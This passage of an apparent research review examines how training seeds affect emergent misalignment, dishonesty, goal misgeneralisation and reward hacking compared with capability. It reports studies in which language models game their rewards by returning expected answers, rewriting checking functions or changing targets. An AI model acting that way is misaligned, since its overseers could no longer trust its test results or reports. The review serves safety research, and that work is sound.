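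The two Qwen3-235B runs ended with nearly equal effects (1.02 and 1.21), so the seed may have changed when misalignment appeared more than how strong it became. If so, an early stopping point that was safe in one run might not be safe in the next. But the timing depends on the same threshold as the classification, and noise can easily push a small effect above that threshold at one checkpoint and below it at another. Part of the 12-step difference may therefore come from the test.

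None of this compares misalignment with general capability. The only skill that Schreiber and Goldstein tracked through training was writing insecure code, and they scored each run relative to its own starting and final levels. Two runs that ended at quite different skill levels would therefore both reach 100%.

When they fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the unfinished sentences. The two-in-twelve figure therefore depends on the choice of insecure code. Seeds may still matter as much with the medical data, since a strong effect will pass a threshold on every seed even if its size varies. Medical advice is also closer than insecure code to the test's subject, harm and safety, so part of the result may be ordinary learning of the trained behaviour.

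### Truthfulness and honesty

Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same fine-tuned models TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Training on insecure code significantly reduced accuracy compared with training on secure code in 13 combinations of model and seed, while emergent misalignment appeared in seven. The drop in accuracy occurred with both seeds in four models and with only one seed in five others.

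The seeds therefore disagree more often here than on the alignment test. The count of five may be too high, because another table in the paper lists two of those models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, as unaffected by training on code. As with alignment, the threshold also creates some of this disagreement, but how much cannot be estimated because the paper does not report the TruthfulQA effects for each seed.

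The two tests also gave different results. Only five of the 15 affected combinations had both lower TruthfulQA accuracy and emergent misalignment. Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both seeds but lost accuracy on only one. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same alignment score therefore cannot assume that its truthfulness is unchanged.

The timing differs between seeds more dramatically than for alignment:

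| Model | Seed | Last version without a significant drop in TruthfulQA accuracy | Share of coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | Step 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | Step 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 32 | 93.2% |

Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish two patterns of learning. In some runs, the model learns the coding task before it becomes less truthful, while in others it becomes less truthful as it learns the task, as if it were learning deception in general. Each model in the table showed a different pattern on each of its two seeds. If this result holds up, the pattern depends partly on chance and not just on the model, which would be a clear case of path dependence. But the result rests on two runs per model and on noisy thresholds.

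TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, so a lower score could reflect lost knowledge instead of dishonesty. GPT-4o scored 75.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. A few thousand insecure programs seem unlikely to destroy knowledge about common misconceptions that the same number of secure programs left intact, so the drop is probably dispositional, at least in part. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure each fine-tuned model's beliefs separately, as Ren and colleagues did.

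The evidence on honesty across seeds is thin. Most of it comes from one test, which was run on two seeds per model and cannot distinguish lying from error.

### When runs on the same data come out very differently

Dubiński and colleagues, who used three to ten seeds in most of their experiments, found the largest difference between seeds. In one experiment, they trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that can give a model a harmful persona, using a technique meant to keep that persona from appearing. On the standard test, the technique worked in nine runs and failed in one. Four of the ten runs never showed the persona, and three others showed it in at most 1% of answers.

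When Dubiński and colleagues changed the test conditions, runs that had looked alike behaved very differently. Under one condition, some models never adopted the persona, while others adopted it in up to 90% of answers. Each rate comes from 1,000 answers, and sampling noise typically shifts a rate by less than two percentage points, so nearly all of this spread must come from differences between the fine-tuned models.

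This example of underspecification may not be typical. With a differently worded version of the technique, the persona disappeared from the standard test in every run and returned only under conditions much closer to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues warn against generalizing from these results, and they report no capability scores for the ten runs.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in various proportions, and the differences between mixtures seem to have been larger than the differences between seeds. On some questions, misalignment rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. They suspected noise, so they trained six models instead of three at several of these proportions. The 95% intervals at the high and low points did not overlap, though intervals based on six runs tend to be somewhat too narrow.

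Some skills can also depend on the fine-tuning seed. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that some seeds generalised a trained pattern to new cases while others did not, and the training loss did not distinguish the two groups. Because the new cases had correct answers, this generalisation is closer to a capability than to a disposition, like the BERT result of McCoy and colleagues.

### Why most runs might still agree

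Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is quite predictable. In the original study, the most misaligned open model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. To create cleaner examples, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent.

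The effect appeared with every dataset in all nine models tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It was weaker in Google's Gemma models and stronger in Qwen and Llama. This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found the effect in few models, but both results can be true if harmful advice is a stronger cause than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment supports this explanation.

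If seeds determined whether misalignment occurred at all, a long series of successes across different models would be unlikely, though such a series doesn't directly show that seeds agree. Suppose each run had only an 80% chance of producing a misaligned model. With nine models, three datasets and one run per combination, all 27 runs would succeed only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation doesn't show how much misalignment rates vary among successful runs.

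A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to be harmful in general. The general solution may be easier to learn, which could explain the consistency. According to Betley, Cocola and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found that the narrow solution requires a larger change to the model's weights for the same training performance. A later paper by Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that training also reaches the general solution more efficiently and that this solution is more stable.

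If so, most seeds would lead to general misalignment, which would be bad for safety but would also mean low variance across seeds. The preference for the general solution might be weaker with insecure code, which would help explain why results on code are less consistent.

Zhang and colleagues looked for fine-tuning runs that learned the narrow task as well as others but stayed better aligned. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update). They then recorded the largest difference in alignment score between two runs where the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss.

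They found no convincing case. The largest difference shrank steadily as they used more test questions, as it would if it came mostly from noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell, so two seeds that reach the same loss would probably end up about equally misaligned.

This is evidence against the kind of underspecification that would make seeds matter, but Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed, and searched with only one model and one dataset. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also show that training loss can fail to reflect large differences in how runs generalise. Loss may be a good guide to behaviour that grows gradually with training, but a poor guide to behaviour that appears suddenly in only some runs.

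### Predicting misalignment from other measurements

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how often a fine-tuned model shows a trained behaviour in its training domain and how often it shows it elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with many different settings on unsafe or sycophantic (flattering) advice. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate in the domain of the training data, such as medical questions, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, such as home repairs. Then approximately

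$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. The same α and β fitted different models and settings well for a given pair of domains, as long as training could change all layers of the model.

With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a run that gives unsafe medical advice 80% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 47% of the time. A run at 90% in medicine would be at 56% in home repairs. If all seeds follow the same line, researchers can largely predict one rate from the other. But the line doesn't determine where each seed will fall on it, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not report comparing seeds.

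The fit is also less exact than it looks. The settings produced a wide range of rates, so a line can fit well overall even if it misses individual models by several points. To test the line, Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's rates from the other models. The median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

The sycophancy result is relevant to honesty because a flattering model often tells users what they want to hear. Models trained to flatter users in one domain did so about as often in others. If different seeds produced equally sycophantic models in the training domain, we would therefore expect them to be similarly sycophantic elsewhere. We would still not know whether those models also lie about facts when nobody is asking for approval.

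In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, to predict which prompts would produce harmful answers afterwards. They ran it on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts, and compared its internal activity. The closer the activity for a prompt was to the average for the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

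This suggests that the original model and the data largely determine where misalignment appears, and that the fine-tuning seed matters less. But Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of prompts at similar distances, which smooths out the peculiarities of individual prompts, where two runs might differ. They also selected the model layer that gave the best correlation. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's earlier internal activity and could explain only 20% to 50% of the variation. Fine-tuning seeds, the data and noise in the scores could each account for some of the rest.

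The finding also suggests that pretraining seeds may matter. If a prompt's position in the original model's internal activity determines whether it produces harmful answers, a new pretraining run that arranged prompts differently could change which prompts produce them, much as Chang and colleagues found for refusal. All the seed comparisons of emergent misalignment described here vary only fine-tuning, so they do not test this.

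Small changes to the data can also have large effects. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, and the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. Emergent misalignment is therefore fragile to changes in the data, but this doesn't imply that it varies between seeds, because a behaviour can depend on trivial features of the data and still appear reliably whenever the data are the same.

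### Shared features inside fine-tuned models

If different seeds produce misalignment through the same internal changes, we have more reason to expect similar behaviour across seeds. A preliminary analysis posted on a forum tested whether the changes match by fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model with three seeds each and listing the 200 features that changed most in each run. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can extract and often interpret.

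The three Llama runs had 145 of their 200 most changed features in common, and the three Qwen runs had 158. Some features fall just outside the top 200, so a second comparison checked how many of one seed's 100 most changed features were among another seed's 200 most changed. The share was between 93% and 100%.

The result was less uniform for features related to misalignment, of which the analysis had identified ten in each model. In Llama, all ten were on the lists of all three seeds. In Qwen, nine were on at least two lists, but only five were on all three. Ten features are too few to tell whether those related to misalignment are less stable than the rest. Two seeds that change the same features may also still behave differently, since the features may change by different amounts or respond to different prompts.

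Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Restoring the finance model's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced its misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%.

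All three runs used optimiser seed 0, so a shared random start could have contributed to the overlap. Runs on identical data but with different seeds might therefore overlap no more than these did. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge they have not shown that the same heads would recur with independent seeds.

Li and colleagues also dispute that all emergently misaligned models share one internal direction of misalignment. In one model, the directions they found after training on medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (cosine −0.04). The data therefore seem to influence how misalignment arises internally. This is compatible with close agreement between seeds, because changing the seed doesn't change the data.

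### A benchmark with one run per combination

Researchers could use an existing benchmark to compare emergent misalignment with capability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination (stating false things as facts), and measures capability, coherence and refusal on the same models. It covers eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, but with only one seed for each of the 104 combinations.

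The study's main finding is that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in quite different ways, as when one is deceptive and the other abusive. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of this difference comes from the models and data and how much from chance. Two runs on the same data might also have similar overall rates but different kinds of misalignment.

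Domingues and colleagues paired nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless version that had the same prompts, and trained both with the same seed. Using the same seed doesn't rule out training randomness as a source of differences between the two models, although they argue that it does. The seed can give both runs the same starting point and order of examples, but the different answers soon make the runs diverge, and another seed might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

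Still, the benchmark already has most of what a proper seed study would need. If Domingues and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for even one model and dataset with ten or twenty seeds, they could compare the variation in deception or sycophancy with the variation in capability across the same runs. They could also see whether the kinds of misalignment stay the same when the overall rate does.

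## Reward hacking and learned goals across reinforcement-learning seeds

The clearest evidence that a seed can change what a model pursues while leaving its skill intact comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 on agents that learned simple video games by trial and error. These agents are tiny compared with language models, but their goals and skills are easy to measure separately. The corresponding evidence in language models is about reward hacking, where disposition and skill are much harder to separate.

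### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

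Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorises a sequence of moves. It also requires a substitute goal, such as moving right, that correlates with reward in training but not in the test. Langosco and colleagues think most real problems meet both conditions. Which goal an agent learns then depends mostly on what its architecture and training method make easy to learn, so all seeds may learn the same wrong goal.

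To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the test but its path is more probable under the assumption that it is pursuing some goal *R* than under a fixed set of reactions *d* with no goal behind them. The probability under goal pursuit is averaged over possible goals with weights η(*R*).

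They checked this definition on constructed paths in a grid. A path leading to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ with a goal and e⁻³⁰ without one. A path that mostly wandered at random had probabilities of e⁻⁷² and e⁻⁶⁹, so the method correctly classified it as a failure of skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, so it seemed to have learned the colour and not the shape. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple seeds, but they don't say how many. They also found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the CoinRun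 test if it had been placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels.

### A preference that changes with the seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the maze experiment with far more agents. They first noticed that the original software shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The original agent may therefore sometimes have chosen the gem because it could see no other object.

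They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours and no dead ends. One run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents, usually 100 per setting. Agents in the same setting differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes.

Each agent then ran through the same 1,000 test mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a typical trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. They treated 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object ran into an invisible second object about 20% of the time.

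The agents in this table all learned to reach a yellow line:

| Background | Choice in the test | Preferences across 100 agents | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly prefer the gem, several have no preference | Mostly intact |
| Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many prefer the line, others the gem | Mostly intact |
| Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference | Some loss among agents that prefer red |

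The second row is the important one. Two agents trained identically except for the seed could solve mazes equally well and still go for different objects.

This happens because the agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red grid or the green one, and training rewards both equally. This is a small, fully visible case of underspecification. An agent that relies on green can see a green line and may choose it over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape. An agent that relies on red barely detects the green line, so it goes to the gem.

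If this is right, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It did, with an R² of 0.56, which leaves nearly half the variation unexplained. Agents trained to find a red line on a black background have only one colour grid to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which doesn't fit the explanation at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

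The study comes closest to directly testing whether dispositions vary more than capabilities, since it measures both on the same runs. But its design gave preferences much more room to vary. The mazes were only five squares by five, so nearly every agent took close to the fewest possible steps, while training was designed to leave the choice of objects open.

When the test colours moved further from the training colours, competence varied too. Some agents trained on a yellow line became much worse at finding any object when the choice included a blue line. One agent trained on a white line did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The choice of colour grid can determine a preference in one test and a failure of skill in another. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs similarly differed on a test with right answers.

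Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents on the white line and searched for unusual ones. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They searched many measurements, so they were likely to find something unusual, but they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, and sampling noise could not produce one this strong. If the true rate is one run in 512, a study with ten seeds would have about a 2% chance of including such a run.

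### Twenty runs of a model that could cheat on its tests

The CoinRun agents learned a different goal even though their reward was correct. In reward hacking, the reward has a loophole that the model exploits to score well. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with enough seeds to compare how much alignment-relevant dispositions and capabilities vary in a language model.

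Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on short Python problems. The prompt showed one test that the code had to pass, and several other tests were hidden. The reward was for passing the visible test, with a small deduction for long code, so the model could earn it by returning the expected answer without solving the problem. Ten runs used this reward. Ten more also subtracted a penalty whenever a classifier flagged likely cheating, based on the model's internal activity after it was asked about its truthfulness.

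After 120 training steps, each model attempted 60 new problems. The hacking gap is the share of problems on which the model's code passed the visible test but failed another. Jiang and colleagues call a run collapsed if the code passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, hacking if the gap exceeds 30%, and "alive and honest" otherwise.

| End state | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
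| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 7 |

Changing the reward affects behavior. The difference in the number of honest runs has a p-value of 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The drop in hacking runs alone, from seven to two, has a p-value of 0.07.

The labels make the seeds look more varied than they were. Without the penalty, the one "honest" run passed the visible test on 5 of 60 problems and passed all tests on none of them. It was close to collapse, and its scores give no evidence that it held back from hacking. The seven hacking runs had gaps between 0.88 and 0.98, and each passed all tests on exactly one problem. So every run that learned to earn much reward did so by hacking. The seed affected whether a run learned to earn much reward, which is closer to a difference in capability than in disposition.

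With the penalty, the nine runs that didn't collapse look like this:

| Seed | Visible pass rate *V* | True pass rate *T* | Gap *V* − *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.233 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.383 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.350 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.067 | 0.850 |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.517 | 0.267 | 0.250 |

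Only seed 7 stands out. Seed 5 counts as hacking because its gap of 0.333 is above the cut-off of 0.3, but with 60 problems, that difference is only half a standard error. A slightly different set of answers could have put seed 5 among the non-hacking runs.

### Comparing the hacking gap with the true pass rate

Across the nine runs, the standard deviation is 0.243 for the gap and 0.114 for the true pass rate, so hacking appears to vary about twice as much as competence. Without seed 7, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.089 and 0.069. The paired test for unequal variances gives *t* = 4.4 with seed 7, well above the threshold of 2.4, but only 0.7 without it. However, the test assumes normally distributed scores, and nine runs with one extreme value fit that assumption poorly.

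Seed 7 still belongs in the analysis, because if reinforcement learning occasionally produces a run that hacks almost everywhere, that run is the most important result in the table. But we know very little about how often such runs occur, since one in nine is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 50%. As with other two-peaked outcomes, it is best to describe the groups separately. Eight runs had gaps of 0.08 to 0.33, and seed 7 had a gap of 0.85.

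Measurement noise also complicates the comparison. The rates are all multiples of 1/60, so each model apparently gave one answer per problem. If all problems were equally hard, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.06 in the true pass rate and 0.05 in the gap across the eight runs without seed 7. Subtracting that noise leaves roughly 0.03 for the true pass rate and 0.08 for the gap. This would again suggest that hacking varies more, but assuming equal difficulty overestimates the noise, and eight runs are too few to be sure.

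The two scores aren't independent either, because the gap contains the true pass rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V-T)=\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(T)-2\operatorname{Cov}(V,T).$$

If *V* and *T* varied independently, the gap would vary more than *T* regardless of how much dispositions actually vary. The gap can vary less than *T* only if runs with a higher true pass rate also tend strongly enough to have a higher visible pass rate. Across the nine runs, the correlation between the two rates is negative (−0.62) because seed 7 has the highest *V* and the lowest *T*. Without seed 7, it is about 0.3.

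*T* is also an imperfect measure of competence, because hacking lowers it. Seed 7 fully solved 4 of 60 problems, while the other eight seeds solved between 14 and 27. Seed 7 may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill and stopped using it because the shortcut earned just as much reward. To tell which, Jiang and colleagues would have to give each trained model problems with no visible test, or otherwise get it to attempt a proper solution. The hacking score also depends on competence, since a model too weak to pass even the visible test scores zero.

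### When seeds should agree about a loophole

Other runs gave similar results across seeds. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a 2026 study of flawed automatic graders, accepted answers rose, correct answers fell and hacking grew in all five seeds, which shared the same starting data. On average, the hacked share of accepted answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. But the model was already hacking heavily before reinforcement learning began, so hacking did not have to emerge during training in any of the runs.

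The seed probably matters most for which tricks the model discovers, because training can reinforce only tricks that the model has produced during the run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this to predict which flaws in a language-model judge will be exploited during training. It estimates how often the starting model writes each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. If *r* is the chance that a single response is both of a given kind and accepted, a training step with 256 responses will contain 256*r* such responses on average.

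Whether a run finds a loophole should depend on the seed only when the loophole is rare, as two invented values of *r* illustrate. If *r* is one in 100, a run produces two or three rewarded uses in the first step, so every seed will find the loophole almost at once. If *r* stays constant at one in 100,000, a run of 120 steps averages only 0.3 rewarded uses, and about three runs in four will never produce one.

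The study used three seeds, but it also changed how many examples of each exploit were planted in the starting data from one seed to the next (0.3%, 1.2% or 4%), so a difference between its runs could come from the seed or from the data.

### How well the training recipe predicts hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before running the training, when hacking would take over. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are hacks. In their main setting, a model solved programming problems and could write its own function for testing the solution, so it could earn full reward with a test that accepted anything.

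Their simulator doesn't model the weights. For each training problem it keeps the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws a batch of imaginary answers from those probabilities, and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

$S_t$ holds the probabilities at step *t*, $B_t$ is the batch, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while the β term makes hacking more likely on other problems after a hack on one is rewarded. The working version applies the update on a log-odds scale. Deng and colleagues learned α and β from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other recipes.

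The researchers checked each forecast against ten real runs per recipe. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. Onset also depended heavily on the recipe. Problem orders that the researchers designed and chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Drawing more answers per problem made onset earlier, probably because rare hacks turn up sooner.

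A median over several runs averages out most of the effect of the seed, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that hacking depends mainly on the recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset time of the other five, the error was 23.5%, twice the simulator's, and the rank correlation was only 0.67. If onset times are normally distributed, an error of that size implies a standard deviation between runs of the same recipe of around 40% of the typical onset time.

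| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Smallest error for a recipe | 0% | 0% |
| Largest error for a recipe | 19.3% | 44.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both zeros come from the same recipe, which had a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step for all of them. Without that recipe, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

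The seed effect may be larger still, because Deng and colleagues count the order of the training problems as part of the recipe. Two of their eight recipes differ only in the random order of the problems, which is a difference in training seed, so part of what the simulator predicts is an effect of the seed.

The study's results don't show whether hacking varies more than competence. It reports correct solutions only as averages, and it counts a working solution as a hack if the model also wrote a dishonest test for it. A rise in hacking can therefore lower the count of correct solutions without any loss of skill. Its dataset records correct answers and hacks at every step of 325 runs, so the two could at least be compared before onset.

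### Differences between model families

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models. Each model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. It could also edit the file that stated the problem and the file that checked the answer. The model received a reward when the check passed, and the researchers separately recorded whether it had correctly solved the original problem.

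Two of the eight models learned to hack with reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, around 1.2% of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked without this step, reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero with the same data.

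Khalifa and colleagues do not report the number of seeds, so each result may rest on a single run. The results therefore do not establish that some model families are prone to hacking and others resist it. If every model had a one-in-four chance of discovering the trick under reinforcement learning alone, we would expect two of the eight models to hack, as observed, and a second run might have produced a different two.

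Evidence for an effect of the fine-tuning data is stronger. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its share of correct solutions reached about 0.78. In three smaller models, the researchers also fixed the number of fine-tuning examples and varied the share that contained cheating solutions (5%, 10% or 20%). The 5% version was the slowest to start hacking in all three models. By chance alone, this would happen one time in 27.

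The seed may also affect how a model hacks. In every one of its hacks, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, almost always rewrote the checking function to accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which is plausible because the fine-tuning examples showed the model how to cheat. But the two models also differ in size, and the smaller one might have settled on a different hack in another run. A seed study that recorded only the rate of hacking would miss such a change.

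### Seeds in the reward model

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model, which has its own training seed, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a language model's answers very differently after the language model was optimised against one of them. The language model's score from that reward model improved, but its score from another reward model trained on the same data did not necessarily improve.

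One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, so that an answer has to satisfy more than one of them. In a simple version, suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the two parts are independent and each model's own error is independent of the others', averaging *m* models leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{m}.$$

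A larger ensemble reduces only the second term. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and that ensembles of reward models from different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a new pretraining run changes a model's weaknesses far more than a new post-training seed does. But some hacking remained even with different pretraining seeds, because the reward models shared certain errors.

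A reward model that overrates an answer has made a capability error, and the language model trained on its scores may become disposed to give that kind of answer. Differences in capability between reward models can therefore lead to differences in disposition between the language models trained on them. A study that reuses the same reward model for every seed will leave out this source of variation.

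## How much capabilities themselves vary between seeds

Dispositions can vary more than capabilities only if capabilities vary fairly little. Few of the studies of refusal, misalignment and reward hacking measured how much capabilities varied among their own models. But other researchers have pretrained the same model many times with different seeds and compared the benchmark scores, usually to learn how much two models' scores can differ by chance.

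### Fifty small language models

Van der Wal and colleagues retrained each of five Pythia models nine times, which gave them ten runs per size with the originals. They tested every run on eight benchmarks. All models scored near chance on four of these, so only the other four are very informative about capability.

On those four, accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. The researchers flagged runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model, and the training loss had spiked in both. This rule can miss failures because bad runs inflate the standard deviation. If two runs in ten failed equally badly and the other eight scored the same, each failure would lie only 1.9 standard deviations from the average.

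The two runs' weight statistics also departed from the usual course of training long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably.

A run that did badly on one test tended to do badly on the others. If the four scores were unrelated and each had a variance of 1, their average would have a variance of 0.25. The actual variance was between 0.58 and 0.98, depending on model size. Averaging several benchmarks therefore doesn't cancel out the effect of the seed.

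Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. On two of the tests, Cohen's kappa between runs peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled near 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak occurred because the models had not yet learned the answers and all chose the same wrong default.

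Finished models can also look stable across seeds because they all do badly on a test. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight runs of the largest model and found the least seed noise on MMLU and two other tests where models this small do little better than guess. Part of the reason is that a score near 25% has less room to vary than one near 50%, but the runs gave nearly identical answers even after a correction for this. They differed most on tests such as HellaSwag, where the model assigns the wrong options almost as much probability as the right one, so a tiny shift can change its answer.

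Occasionally a run lacks a skill altogether. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested five of the 410-million-weight runs on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", and one run never learned to complete them correctly. The five included both of van der Wal and colleagues' outliers, so this may be the same failure.

### Ten models of seven billion weights

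In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights and keeping the data order fixed. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten models. The last column gives the spread expected from chance alone if all questions were equally hard and the runs' results were independent.

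| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Spread between runs (points) | Spread from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MMLU, scored by answer text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, scored by answer letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
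| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.1 |

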